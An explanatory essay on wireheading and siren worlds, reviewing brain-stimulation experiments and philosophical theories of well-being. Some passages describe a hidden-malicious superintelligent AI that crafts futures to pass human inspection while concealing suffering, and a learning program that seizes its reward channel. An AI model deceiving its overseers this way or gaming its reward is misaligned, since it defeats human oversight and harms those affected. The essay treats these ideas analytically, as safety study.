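# Wireheading and Siren Worlds: How to Tell Whether a Future That Looks Good Is Good

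## What wireheading and siren worlds are

Wireheading is the direct stimulation of an agent's reward or pleasure system, without the events that normally trigger it. A siren world is a possible future that looks irresistibly attractive to whoever inspects it but hides something terrible. The first idea comes from neuroscience and science fiction, and the second from Stuart Armstrong's essay *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014). Both raise ethical questions as much as technical ones, because in both cases a life or a world can show signs of going well when it isn't.

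Suppose an inspector, either one person or a committee, must decide whether to bring about a possible future. Ten billion people live in it, and all of them report constant bliss. The inspector can question anyone and take any measurement she can think of. The results all indicate that nobody is afraid or in pain, and that nobody wants anything to change.

She might then discover that each of the ten billion has an implant that runs a current into the brain's pleasure system, while machines feed and wash them. This is wireheading, and it raises the question of whether such a life is worth choosing even if the bliss is real. Or there might be no implants, and the ten billion might be speaking under some compulsion that her questions don't detect, or living off the misery of a population she never thought to look for. In a siren world like this, the problem is what she has failed to see. The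 two are easy to confuse because in both the inspector looks at ten billion smiling faces and wonders whether to trust them.

### Wireheading, in brains and in machines

The American science-fiction writer Larry Niven made the word "wirehead" familiar. According to the Larry Niven Wiki, a reference site run by fans, a "current addict" in his stories has a wire running from the back of the head to the pleasure centre of the brain, and feels bliss when he plugs a transformer called a droud into a power source. Niven modelled the idea on experiments of the 1950s in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever to get a current in the brain.

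The origin of the word "wirehead" is less certain than most accounts suggest. They usually credit Niven's novella "Death by Ecstasy", which the magazine *Galaxy* printed in January 1969 under the title "The Organleggers". But in *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, a reader who browsed his copy of the novella found only the phrase "current addiction". He did find "wirehead" in a later Niven story, "The Defenseless Dead", from 1973. Another contributor remembered wireheads in the novels of William S. Burroughs but had not gone back to check. Cordwainer Smith had already put such a device, without the name, in a story from April 1959. This evidence is informal, and someone browsing a reprint can miss a word, so it casts only some doubt on the 1969 date.

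"Death by Ecstasy" opens with the discovery of Owen Jennison, a spaceman who has apparently starved to death in a locked apartment with a droud plugged into his head. His friend, a detective, refuses to believe that he did it to himself. Wireheads in Niven's fiction usually die this way because they stop looking after their bodies. These deaths make the stories vivid, but they also make the ethics too easy, because starvation is a good reason to avoid the wire whatever one thinks about pleasure. In the inspector's future, machines feed the ten billion, so this objection no longer applies. If something is still wrong with their lives, it must be something other than an early death.

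Niven also imagined the "tasp", a device that triggers the pleasure centre from a distance without surgery. His characters regard using it on someone without their consent as a violation. The ten billion's reports of bliss also don't show whether they consented, because people would report the same bliss whether they had queued for their implants or woken up with them.

Writers on artificial intelligence use "wireheading" for something similar. A program that learns by trial and error receives a number, its reward, and adjusts its behaviour to receive more. Its designers intend the number to track success at some task. If the program can control the channel that delivers the number, it can set the reward to its maximum and leave the task undone. One commenter on Armstrong's essay describes this as a learner settling on the hypothesis that pushing its own reward button is good. The hypothesis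 fits all the program's data, because the button was pressed every time the program was rewarded, but it is not at all what the designers wanted the program to learn.

In both uses, a signal that normally accompanies something good occurs without it. People ordinarily get pleasure from food, company and success, and the program ordinarily gets reward for completing tasks. The wire and the seized channel produce the pleasure or reward directly, without any of these.

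The comparison stops being useful when we ask whether wireheading is bad for the one who is wireheaded. The reward in a simple learning program is a number in a register, and we need not suppose that the program enjoys it. When such a program wireheads itself, its designers lose something, but there may be no one else who is better or worse off. A human wirehead presumably feels pleasure from the current, and on some views of well-being that pleasure is what makes a life good. An engineer calls the seized channel a failure because the designers did not get what they wanted. That reason does not apply to the ten billion, who did not come into existence to complete anybody's task. Anyone who argues that their lives are a failure has to explain what they themselves are missing.

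### A world designed to pass inspection

Armstrong begins with a superintelligent AI that is malicious and has hidden this. Its makers have constrained it so that it can only design possible future worlds and present them to human inspectors, each with a plan for bringing that world about. If the inspectors approve a world, the plan is carried out and the world comes into being exactly as designed. The constraints also force the AI to perform each of these steps honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of which worlds to offer.

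So the AI designs a world that will win approval and hides as much suffering in it as it can. It might win approval crudely, by using a sequence of coloured flashes to exploit a weakness in human minds, if such a weakness exists. Armstrong thinks a subtler approach would have worked on him. The world at first looks complicated, wrong and a little frightening, but there seems to be something more behind it. The inspector looks closer, finds patterns, and comes to feel that she is learning what makes a life worthwhile. The world seems to confirm ideas she had only half formed, and whenever she investigates a doubt, she finds more evidence of how well the designer understands her. The suffering is hidden at a level of complexity she will never reach.

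This is alarming because the inspector in the story is careful. She investigates, doubts and follows up, and the design exploits the habits that ought to protect her. Armstrong expects some readers to feel sure they would see through it, and invites them to imagine the AI fooling somebody else.

Armstrong uses "inspection criteria" to mean everything the inspector uses to judge a world. The term covers her values and preferences, the measures she uses to summarise what she sees, the way she pursues a first impression, and any scheme she devises to find out what is really going on. One reader of the essay suggested that the AI should hand over its designs in an open format, so that people or other AIs could check whether the inhabitants were really free. That check may well be worth having, but under Armstrong's definition it is one of the inspection criteria, and a designer who knows about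 it will produce a world that passes it.

The argument is that any criteria a human can apply are far simpler than a future universe. Many different worlds will therefore look the same to the inspector, and the AI is free to pick the worst of them. Armstrong allows an exception for criteria so good that they already contain a solution to the problem of what is valuable, but an inspector who had those would hardly need to examine possible worlds.

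The difference in size shows only that many worlds will look alike to the inspector. The AI also needs some of those worlds to contain terrible suffering that leaves no trace anywhere she looks. This is easy to grant for a universe of galaxies. It is less obvious for one planet with ten billion people and an inspector who can interview every one of them. The AI would need either victims outside the ten billion or a form of misery that no interview or brain scan can detect. Whether the second is possible depends on how good the available tests of human feeling are, which can't be settled by reasoning about the size of universes and requires evidence.

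### Sirens, marketing and eutopias

Armstrong describes a second sort of world, the marketing world, which arises when the only pressure on a design is to impress the inspector by any means available. Nobody has deliberately put suffering in it, but it may still be terrible, because whatever would have made it good was sacrificed wherever it conflicted with looking good. He uses an old example from discussions of AI, in which wiring people's mouths into smiles is a more reliable way to *demonstrate* maximal happiness than making them happy.

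A eutopia, by contrast, is a future that is good, whether or not it looks impressive to an outsider. Armstrong points out that its inhabitants would not announce their happiness for the benefit of a hypothetical observer, and that people who constantly proclaim their happiness are probably not happy. If the ten billion say they are blissful when the inspector asks, that is ordinary testimony, but if she finds them saying it to one another unprompted all day, she has some reason to suspect that the reports exist for her benefit.

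In the comments on the essay, a reader asked how siren worlds differ from marketing worlds. Armstrong appears to have replied that siren worlds are "optimised to be bad and hide this fact", whereas marketing worlds are optimised to appear good and their badness follows indirectly. To make this exact, let A(w) be the apparent value of a world w, meaning how good it is by the inspection criteria, and let V(w) be its actual value, meaning how good it is by the correct standard, whatever that turns out to be.

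- The designer of a siren world looks for the lowest V(w) among all the worlds whose A(w) is high enough to win approval.
- The designer of a marketing world looks for the highest A(w) and ignores V(w).
- In a eutopia V(w) is high, and A(w) may be anything.

An inspector might not be able to tell the first two apart by looking. A marketing world might even contain hidden horrors, if hiding them were the easiest way to make the world look good. It would still count as a marketing world because the horrors were not the aim.

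Armstrong then drops the designer from the argument. If a superintelligent AI could design a siren world, that world is already among the possible futures, just as the combination that opens a safe exists before any burglar finds it. The evil AI was there to make the possibility easy to picture. Even without it, some possible futures full of suffering would pass inspection.

This argument seems to show that such worlds exist, provided one accepts that the AI could have succeeded in the first place. But "optimised" is an awkward word for them, since a world that nobody designed has not been optimised for anything. An undesigned siren world is best understood as one that a malicious designer *would have* chosen, because its apparent value is so high and its actual value so low that the combination would be an extraordinary coincidence in a world picked at random. Such worlds are rare, as Armstrong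 accepts. Concealment takes a great deal of machinery, and being happy may well be easier than pretending to be. Their existence also doesn't determine how likely an inspector is to end up with one, which depends on how she searches.

### What would make the ten billion badly off

Armstrong's story works without a definition of "bad", because the AI in it hides unmitigated suffering, which is bad on any serious account of well-being. In the world of implants, though, there may be no suffering, so whether anything is wrong depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort theories about this into three families.

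Hedonism is the view that a life goes well only to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. If the ten billion feel steady pleasure, a hedonist would say their lives are going very well and wouldn't care that the pleasure comes from wires.

Desire theory holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are fulfilled. A common refinement counts instead the desires she would have if she were well informed. A desire theorist would ask whether the ten billion people have what they want. She would also have to ask whether the desires they had before the implants still count, because a current strong enough to produce constant bliss may also change what people want.

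According to objective-list theory, some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Its defenders would ask whether the ten billion understand anything about their situation, care for anyone, or ever finish anything. Pleasure is normally on the list too, so their bliss counts in their favour, but it has to make up for the many other goods they lack.

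An inspector with no settled view about well-being can still fear siren worlds, because all three theories condemn what a siren world hides. She can't judge the implants the same way, because the theories disagree about them. Two inspectors might agree on every fact about the world with the implants, including the hidden ones, and still disagree about whether to choose it.

### Bad, hidden and hard to leave

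A future can therefore be bad without hiding its badness from the inspector. A prison state that tortures people in public squares is one example. The future of the ten billion may be another, since the proposal might describe the implants on its first page and the life they produce might still be a poor one. If so, that future is bad, but it is not a siren world, because a siren world has to conceal what is bad about it.

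A future can also be a trap, which is a state that is bad by the standard in use and that its occupants cannot leave or no longer try to leave. Whether a state is a trap depends on the standard, so a hedonist may approve of a room full of people with wirehead implants that an objective-list theorist would call a trap. A good state with no exit is not a trap, though there may be other objections to keeping people in it. A trap need not involve deception. The society in Niven's stories knows what the wire does to addicts, and the stories show only one who recovers.

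The second half of the definition, about people who no longer try to leave, is harder to apply. Suppose that every implant has an easy-to-reach off switch and that none of the ten billion people has touched theirs in a hundred years. We would expect this if the current had removed the wish to reach for the switch, though a hedonist may take it as the best possible evidence that the world is good. The inspector, watching from outside, would see the same contented people whether or not the current had removed that wish.

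## Finding out what a wirehead feels

The inspector can see that the ten billion leave the off switch untouched, but she wants to know what they feel. The scientists who first put electrodes into the brains of living rats had the same problem. Their rats worked harder for an electric current than for food, which looked so much like delight that the places where the current had this effect became known as "pleasure centres". Later experiments give good reason to doubt the name, because an animal can work hard for something that gives it little or no pleasure. The same may be true of people, and some who received the current have described how it felt.

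### Rats at the lever

The discovery happened by accident in 1953, when the psychologist James Olds was working at McGill University with Peter Milner, who taught him how to stimulate brains. They were aiming electrodes at an area of the rat midbrain that controls sleep, but in one rat the electrode missed. Olds described what happened next in a 1956 article, which HedWeb's *James Olds* reprints in part. The rat received a brief current whenever it went to one corner of a large box, and it kept going back. At first the two men thought the rat was curious, but they soon found that they could lead it to almost any spot by giving it a pulse for each step in the right direction. They then deprived it of food for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash in both arms. Halfway down the right arm, they gave it the current. The rat learned to go to that point, and it stopped there every time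 without going on to the food.

In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds recalled that his first rat stayed in its corner "with an excited and happy look". He joked that he could tell because he had lived among rats and learned their language, but nothing in the experiment measured happiness.

*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported a test on 15 rats. Each rat had an electrode in one part of its brain and could press a large lever to send a current through the electrode. The experimenters kept the current available for three hours a day and turned it off for half an hour, and compared the rat's behaviour in the two periods. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the experimenters divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat pressed at least once.

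SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, list the results by site. Four rats had electrodes in the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus. They responded in 75 to 92 per cent of the intervals with the current on and 6 to 21 per cent with it off. Two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, which is part of the hearing pathway, never responded with the current on but responded in 21 to 31 per cent of the intervals with it off, so they were apparently avoiding it. At some other sites the current made almost no difference. Most sites were tested in only one or two rats, so the map was rough.

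Olds and Milner called the stimulation "rewarding in the sense that the experimental animal will stimulate itself". That definition is purely behavioural, and it is sound. But psychologists of the 1950s readily inferred reward from reinforcement, and pleasure from reward. Sixty years later, Norgren (2015) still wrote in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that Olds and Milner's paper "brought pleasure into the brain".

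A little later, *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reported the rates that made the work famous. When the pedal did nothing, a rat pressed it by accident about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. With a rewarding electrode, the rate ranged from about 200 presses an hour when the electrode was in the front of the forebrain to about 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus and 7,000 in one part of the midbrain.

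A rat's pressing rate depended partly on the apparatus and on where the electrode landed, so a rate thirty-five times higher doesn't show that the fastest rats felt thirty-five times as much pleasure as the slowest. Each press delivered at most half a second of current, so a rat had to press about 7,000 times an hour to keep the current on almost without a break. Olds also found that in some parts of the brain the rate kept rising as he raised the current, while in others it reached its maximum at once. He inferred that the rate probably depended on how many "reward" cells surrounded the tip of the electrode.

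The drive was strong. Rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet to reach the pedal, and they put up with more pain than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours would for a meal. In 1958 Olds estimated that the drive was at least twice as strong as hunger in some animals, and in his later account the rats took four times as much shock. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate.

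The rats didn't seem to need more stimulation over time for the same effect, as drug users who develop tolerance do. Those that had the pedal for an hour a day usually kept pressing at the same rate for as long as Olds tested them, which was months in some cases. Only the rats with forebrain electrodes seemed to get enough. One of them pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had the pedal for one hour or all 24.

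The experiments most often cited as a warning about wireheading made hungry rats choose between brain stimulation and food. In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave deprived rats this choice, and some took the stimulation at the cost of the food they needed. Olds described a similar experiment in which rats had 45 minutes a day at a food pedal, just long enough to eat their only meal of the day and stay healthy. Once a second pedal offered brain stimulation, they gave up food almost completely and would have starved if the experimenter had not stepped in. The short session made the choice unusually harsh, because a rat with food available all day could have had both.

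Olds used a maze to answer colleagues who suspected that the current was not a reward. They had two objections. The current might merely excite the rat, which would then keep hitting the pedal by accident because the box was small and the pedal was large. Or each pulse might leave an unpleasant after-effect, like an itch, which the next pulse relieved. In the maze, the only reward was the current. The rats made fewer errors from trial to trial, and they improved even on the first run of the day, 24 hours after the last pulse. That run took them over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 on the fourth. An itch probably wouldn't last overnight, so the rats must have remembered the current and gone looking for it.

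It doesn't follow that the rats enjoyed it when they got there. Olds's 1956 article reports that when he cut the current, the rat pressed the lever about seven times and went to sleep, but a single free pulse was enough to start it pressing again. If the current had been the best thing in the rat's life, we might expect it to have kept trying for longer. At least part of the urge to press seems to have come from having just received a pulse.

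The psychologist Warren Roberts found that at certain sites an animal would work to turn the stimulation on and then work quickly to turn it off. Or it would press very fast while it was confined to the box, but leave as soon as it found a way out. Olds thought the current at these sites excited opposed sets of neurons at once. An inspector who saw the animal only in the closed box would conclude from its fast pressing that it loved being there.

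### What the first patients reported

People with electrodes in their brains could say what the current felt like. The earliest were patients of Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, who began implanting electrodes in people with schizophrenia in the 1950s because he thought the illness was a disorder of emotion. According to *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders*, his patients felt pleasure when he stimulated the septal area, but the treatment did them little good, and complications such as infections and seizures were common at first.

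In 1963 Heath described two men who carried push-buttons and could stimulate their own brains. One, who had narcolepsy, pressed the button for the septal area often and sometimes frantically. He said that it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, and that he kept pressing because he never reached it. The other man had epilepsy and could choose among several sites. He most often stimulated a site in the thalamus, though he found another site more pleasant. The thalamic site made him feel that he was about to recover a memory, but he could never quite grasp it, and this irritated him. Someone who only counted his presses would have picked the wrong site as his favourite.

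The best-known of Heath's patients is B-19, a man of 24 whom Charles Moan and Heath described in *Septal Stimulation for the Initiation of Heterosexual Behavior in a Homosexual Male* (1972). B-19 stimulated himself as many as 1,500 times in a session. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal. When the researchers took the device away, he protested and pleaded for a few more presses. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that readers overestimate how much pleasure B-19 felt. B-19 was aroused and wanted to press again, but the stimulation by itself did not bring him to orgasm, and the paper does not record him exclaiming about how good it felt. Berridge's caution is reasonable, but B-19 did use the word "pleasure", and a critic who dismisses that report needs some reason to think he was mistaken or misreported.

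B-19's testimony is weak evidence even if he was sincere, for the same reasons that the work is disgraceful. As the paper's title makes plain, the purpose was to turn a gay man heterosexual. The researchers arranged for him to have sex with a prostitute while they recorded his brain activity. The psychologist Alan Baumeister reviewed the Tulane programme in 2000 and judged it dubious even by the standards of its day. B-19 was a psychiatric patient, and the doctors who controlled his switch were hoping for a particular result. A man in that position may well say what his doctors want to hear.

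### Compulsion and a request for more

*Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation*, which Russell Portenoy and colleagues published in 1986, describes the clearest human case of compulsion. The journalist Lone Frank retells it in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from her book on deep brain stimulation, a treatment in which surgeons implant electrodes and connect them to a battery under the skin. The patient was a middle-aged American woman with severe chronic pain. She had an electrode in the right side of her thalamus and a device that let her set the current herself. She discovered that the current also gave her an erotic feeling, which was best near full power.

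Over the next two years she spent whole days stimulating herself. She lost interest in her husband and children, often neglected to wash, developed disturbances of her heart rhythm and wore an open sore into the finger that worked the dial. Frank writes that it felt so good that she ignored every other discomfort. But Portenoy and colleagues also recorded that she did not reach orgasm, and that she sometimes begged her family to keep the stimulator away from her, then demanded it back soon afterwards. This looks more like craving than bliss. She may still have felt pleasure, since a heavy drinker may enjoy every glass and still ask his wife to hide the bottle, but her constant use of the stimulator is poor evidence that those two years felt good to her.

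The second case is gentler, and the patient's experience is much better documented. Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins described it in *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012). A 33-year-old German man had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system, to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen to have the battery changed, Synofzik, a neurologist, tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his feelings on a scale from 1 to 10.

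At 1 volt he rated his well-being at about 2 and his anxiety at 8. At 2 volts he rated his well-being at 3 and his anxiety at 6. At 4 volts his well-being reached 10 and his anxiety vanished. He broke into a huge smile and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts he called the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", a kind of ecstasy close to getting out of control, and his anxiety rose to 7. The two of them settled on 3 volts, which left him at about a normal level on both scales.

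The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher setting. He said he felt fine but needed to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, saying that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that a person should leave room for moods to rise and fall. The man accepted this but eventually stopped coming to his check-ups.

His request and his ratings are evidence about different things. The ratings at 4 volts describe how he felt during stimulation at that level. He made the request a day later at 3 volts. It might have been a sensible wish to get back something he remembered enjoying, or the current, which was running through a region heavily involved in motivation, might have caused it. The perfect 10 is also hard to interpret, because his anxiety disappeared at the same moment and a very anxious man may not be able to tell intense pleasure from intense relief. At 5 volts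 he reported anxiety along with ecstasy, and a single question about ecstasy would have missed the anxiety.

### Why wanting can come apart from liking

Kent Berridge of the University of Michigan has spent several decades showing that eagerness is not always a sign of pleasure. If it were, most of these puzzles would go away. He distinguishes "liking", the pleasure in a reward, from "wanting", the motivational pull that makes an animal approach the reward and work for it. The two normally go together, so to separate them he needed a measure of liking that did not depend on how hard the animal was trying to get a reward.

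He found one in the rat's facial expressions. When a sweet solution touches a rat's tongue, the rat licks its lips and sticks out its tongue in a regular rhythm. A bitter solution makes it gape and shake its head. Human infants make similar faces, as *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being* illustrates. The experimenter puts the solution directly into the rat's mouth through a small tube, so the rat doesn't have to want it, look for it or press anything. The expressions don't depend only on the solution's chemistry, because a rat that has learned to associate a sweet taste with sickness starts to gape at it.

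Berridge and his colleagues next destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. Many scientists once thought this chemical messenger produced the brain's pleasure. The rats stopped eating, even with food beside them, and would have starved if nobody had fed them by tube. Yet when sugar reached their tongues, they still made the usual facial expressions of liking. They had apparently lost the motivation to get food but could still enjoy its taste.

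Conversely, mutant mice with unusually high dopamine ran more eagerly to a sweet reward, but their faces showed no extra liking when they tasted it. Some human evidence is consistent with this. *On the physiology of jouissance*, a review of work on the reward system, notes that increasing dopamine is not enough to make people report pleasure.

Berridge and his colleagues found that opioid drugs can increase liking by injecting tiny amounts into different points of the rat's brain and watching its face. The rat showed more liking for sweetness when the drug reached one of a few small "hedonic hotspots", including one in the nucleus accumbens and one in a neighbouring structure, the ventral pallidum. *The Psychology of Desire* (2015) reports that at other points in the accumbens the same drug made the rat want to eat more but changed neither its liking nor its disgust, and that at some points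 it reduced liking. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge calls the circuit for liking small and fragile, and the one for wanting robust. He suggests that this may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer in life than intense desires.

It also suggests why electrodes might so often produce a craving. If the sites that generate wanting are large and those that generate liking are tiny, an electrode placed roughly in the reward system is more likely to land in a wanting site. A current in the lateral hypothalamus can make a well-fed rat eat, and rats will often press a lever to receive the same current. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein had already tested whether the current made food taste better, by putting sugar solution into rats' mouths with the current on and with it off. The rats showed no more signs of liking the sugar with the current on, and if anything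 showed more signs of dislike, so the current was not making them eat by making the food more enjoyable.

This experiment does not quite settle what stimulation feels like. Berridge and Valenstein measured how much the rats liked sugar, and a rat could enjoy the current itself while liking the sugar no more than before. But the result does rule out the most natural explanation of why the rats ate, which is that stimulation made food taste better. It also shows that we can't infer pleasure from eagerness, even in animals very like those used in the experiments that made this inference popular.

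Optogenetics has provided clearer evidence about compulsion. An electrode excites whatever cells lie near its tip, but optogenetics lets researchers make chosen cells sensitive to light and switch on only those. In *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (2018), Vincent Pascoli and colleagues let mice press a lever to activate their own dopamine neurons with light, and the mice readily did so. When the researchers added an electric shock to the lever, some of the mice stopped and others kept pressing.

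The mice that kept pressing had a stronger connection from the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to the dorsal striatum, a deeper region involved in habit. Pascoli and colleagues then strengthened this connection in mice that had given up, which made them compulsive too. Weakening it in the persistent mice had the opposite effect. Strengthening a connection that carries the drive to press had made mice accept more punishment for their reward, and we have no reason to suppose that the reward had become more pleasant. This is an inference, because nobody measured how much the mice liked the reward, but it counts against treating willingness to suffer for the wire as a measure of how good the wire feels.

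### When the current does feel good

In Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, Berridge and his frequent collaborator Morten Kringelbach, a neuroscientist at Oxford, concluded from this evidence that stimulating the classic sites may produce no pleasure at all, only a craving that drives the animal to stimulate itself again. If that were true of every electrode, the inspector could dismiss the ten billion's bliss as a misunderstanding.

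Not every electrode can be producing craving without pleasure, because some patients say plainly that the current feels good. The man in Tübingen smiled as he rated it 10 out of 10 at 4 volts. He also said 5 volts was too much, which counts against the idea that he was simply craving the current, since a craving for more would not obviously lead him to complain of too much. Rats show similar restraint when they can control the current. Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats two levers that both delivered a pulse, but one also raised the current slightly and the other lowered it. By switching between the levers, the rats kept the current within fairly narrow limits for hours. The rats in Olds's experiments appear to have had an unlimited appetite partly because his pedal gave them no way to lower the current.

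During an operation in Toronto in 2003, the neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano treated a woman with severe depression by stimulating area 25, a small region near the base of the brain that Mayberg believed to be overactive in depressed people. They had told the patient that they expected nothing in particular and had asked her to report whatever she noticed. Stimulation through the first electrode contact had no effect, even at 9 volts. They moved to a contact half a millimetre higher, and at 6 volts the woman suddenly asked whether they were doing something to her. She felt a great calm and a sort of lift, and compared it to going outside at the end of winter and finding the first green shoots. The feeling went away when they turned the current off.

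This report is better evidence than B-19's, because the woman noticed the change before anyone mentioned it. It is less clear what she was describing. Mayberg, who talked to Frank about the case, doesn't think she gave the woman any pleasure. She thinks she removed something that had been causing the woman pain, and says that she brings her patients from minus 10 to 0 and no further. Schlaepfer, who stimulates the reward system itself in depressed patients, thinks the inability to feel pleasure is the central symptom of depression and tries to restore that ability. A patient who says she feels lighter can't easily settle their disagreement about what depression is, because she may find it hard to tell pleasure from the end of a long misery.

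They also disagree about what long-term stimulation of the reward system does to people. Mayberg expects patients to demand more and more current. Schlaepfer answered that too strong a current had at worst given his patients a tingling, as if they had drunk too much coffee, and that he had never seen them become manic. But he was treating his patients for depression, and doctors do not set the current for that treatment to produce ecstasy. The patient in Tübingen spent only part of one appointment at the setting he rated 10. Portenoy's patient did keep her stimulator near full power for long periods, but her life does not make that look desirable. Nobody has yet observed bliss as steady as that of the ten billion, so we don't know whether a brain could sustain it for a month, let alone a hundred years.

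Berridge's work makes such bliss at least conceivable. If liking comes from a few small hotspots in the brain, a device that acted only on those might produce real pleasure. But the hotspot experiments mostly increased rats' liking for something sweet in their mouths. A wirehead would need pleasure without any taste, company or success to be pleased about, and the experiments are some way short of producing that.

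### A checklist of evidence for pleasure

The table sets out what the inspector could infer from each thing she might observe in the ten billion.

| Observation | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| They press a lever for the current, even at the cost of food or pain | They want it, at least while it is available | The current may create the urge without the pleasure, and the rate depends on the apparatus and the site |
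| They ask for more, or protest when it stops | They want it and expect something from it | They may be craving it, or remembering an earlier pleasure, or escaping from pain or anxiety |
| They say that it feels good | They feel pleasure, if they are sincere and can judge their own state | They may be pleasing a doctor, or calling relief pleasure, and one question can miss a mixed feeling |
| Their faces show liking when they taste something | They like that taste | A face may react without any conscious feeling, and liking a taste is not the same as liking the current |
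| They stay when they could easily leave | They don't find the state unpleasant enough to go | The current may have removed the wish to leave |

The entry on faces is based on an experiment in which Piotr Winkielman, Berridge and Julia Wilbarger (2005) showed thirsty volunteers pictures of happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. Those shown happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink than those shown angry ones, but reported no change in their mood. Something in them had responded to the drink as better without their feeling it. Berridge accepts this and distinguishes a "liking" reaction, which an observer can measure, from the conscious feeling that usually goes with it. Hedonists care about the feeling, and even a perfect reading of the face would not establish that it is there.

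Sincere reports of how the current feels are the best of this evidence, and the inspector can improve them. She can vary the current without telling people when, as happened by luck in Toronto, and ask about anxiety and frustration as well as pleasure. She should ask with the current off as well as on, because someone who still remembers it as blissful after the craving has faded is a better witness than someone begging for the switch. If people describe the same pleasure under all these conditions, and their faces and choices fit what they describe, she would be unreasonable to insist that they feel nothing. If she has only a hundred years of pressing to go on, she knows that they want the current but not whether they like it.

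## Deciding whether pleasure is enough

Suppose the inspector's checks all confirm that the ten billion people feel intense pleasure and that it has not faded in a hundred years. A hedonist would tell her to bring about this future unless she can find one with more pleasure. Most people would hesitate. Philosophers have argued for fifty years over whether that hesitation is evidence that a good life requires more than pleasure, or only a fact about people's psychology.

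### Smart's electrode operator

The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart discussed wireheading in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, a 1973 book he wrote with Bernard Williams. Smart was a utilitarian with considerable sympathy for hedonism. He imagined a man of the future with several electrodes in his skull, one for the pleasure of eating, one for drinking and one for sex. Automatic factories make almost everything, so the man works a few hours a week and spends the rest of his time using the electrodes.

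Smart considered the practical complaint that the electrode operator's pleasures are barren. Someone who learns the violin can enjoy it for decades and play for other people, while an hour at the switch leads only to more time at the switch. This is a good reason not to use the electrodes in a world with work to do, but it has much less force in the future of the ten billion, where machines do the work and the stimulation never stops.

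Smart thought that part of the remaining disagreement was about the word "happy". On his account, when we call a man happy, we say that he is contented and enjoying himself, but we also express a favourable attitude to his condition. We must be content at the prospect of being in that state ourselves. We can grant that the electrode operator is contented and enjoying himself, but the thought of joining him appals us, so we won't call him happy.

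This explains why inspectors might disagree about the word, but it doesn't give the reluctant inspector an argument. If she withholds the word only because she finds the wire distasteful, the ten billion have no more reason to care than winter swimmers do when other people shudder. She has to name something the ten billion lack and explain why lacking it is bad for them.

### The experience machine

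A year later the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) tried to do this in *The Experience Machine*. He imagined scientists who could stimulate your brain with electrodes so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank. You would pick two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for a few minutes or hours to pick the next two. Inside the tank you would not know you were there. Other people could have tanks too, so nobody would need you to stay outside. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life, and he expected you to refuse.

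Nozick gave three reasons. First, we want to do certain things, and often we want the experience of doing them only because we want to do them. Second, we want to be a certain kind of person, and he thought that someone who had spent years in the tank would be an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly, and neither kind nor unkind. Third, the machine would confine us to a world invented by people, with no chance of contact with anything deeper.

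Nozick then tried to fix the machine by adding a "transformation machine" that would make you the sort of person you wanted to be, and a "result machine" that would produce in the world whatever results you would have produced. He still found the prospect disturbing, because the machines would live our lives for us.

An argument against the tank may fail against the wire, although people often use one case to condemn the other. The tank's occupant believes in the life it supplies, so she thinks she has written a novel when she hasn't. The wire supplies only a feeling, and a wirehead can know exactly where it comes from. Someone who hates the thought of living under an illusion could therefore refuse the tank and accept the wire. Someone else might do the reverse, because the tank at least seems to offer friends, puzzles and hard-won victories. Nozick's point about wanting to do things applies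 to both, since the ten billion do as little as the people in the tanks. His point about a man-made reality is harder to apply to the wire, which doesn't replace the real world, even if the ten billion now ignore it.

### The argument step by step

Nozick moves quickly from our refusal to the falsity of hedonism. Slowed down, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Most people would refuse the machine, even if they thought only of their own good.
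2. They would refuse because they value something besides how their lives feel.
3. If people value something in this way, having it makes their lives go better for them.
4. If hedonism is true, only pleasure makes a life go better in itself.
5. So hedonism is false.

Nobody disputes the fourth premise, which restates hedonism. The others are all open to question, but philosophers were slow to question them. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, the philosopher Dan Weijers (2013) listed more than two dozen authors who had treated the thought experiment as a decisive objection to hedonism or to any view on which well-being depends only on what happens in the mind.

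The least secure step in Nozick's argument is the one from valuing something to its being good for you. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, accepted that we care about more than our experiences, but he pointed out that "matters" has two meanings. If it matters to me whether it rains today, I have hopes that depend on the weather. It doesn't follow that dry weather is a basic ingredient of a good life. Nozick moved between asking what we care about and asking what matters, but his argument needs "matters" to have the second, stronger meaning.

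Nozick answered this in his later book *The Examined Life* (1989). He thought contact with reality is important whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it is important. This fills the gap, but only by asserting that contact with reality matters in itself, which a hedonist denies.

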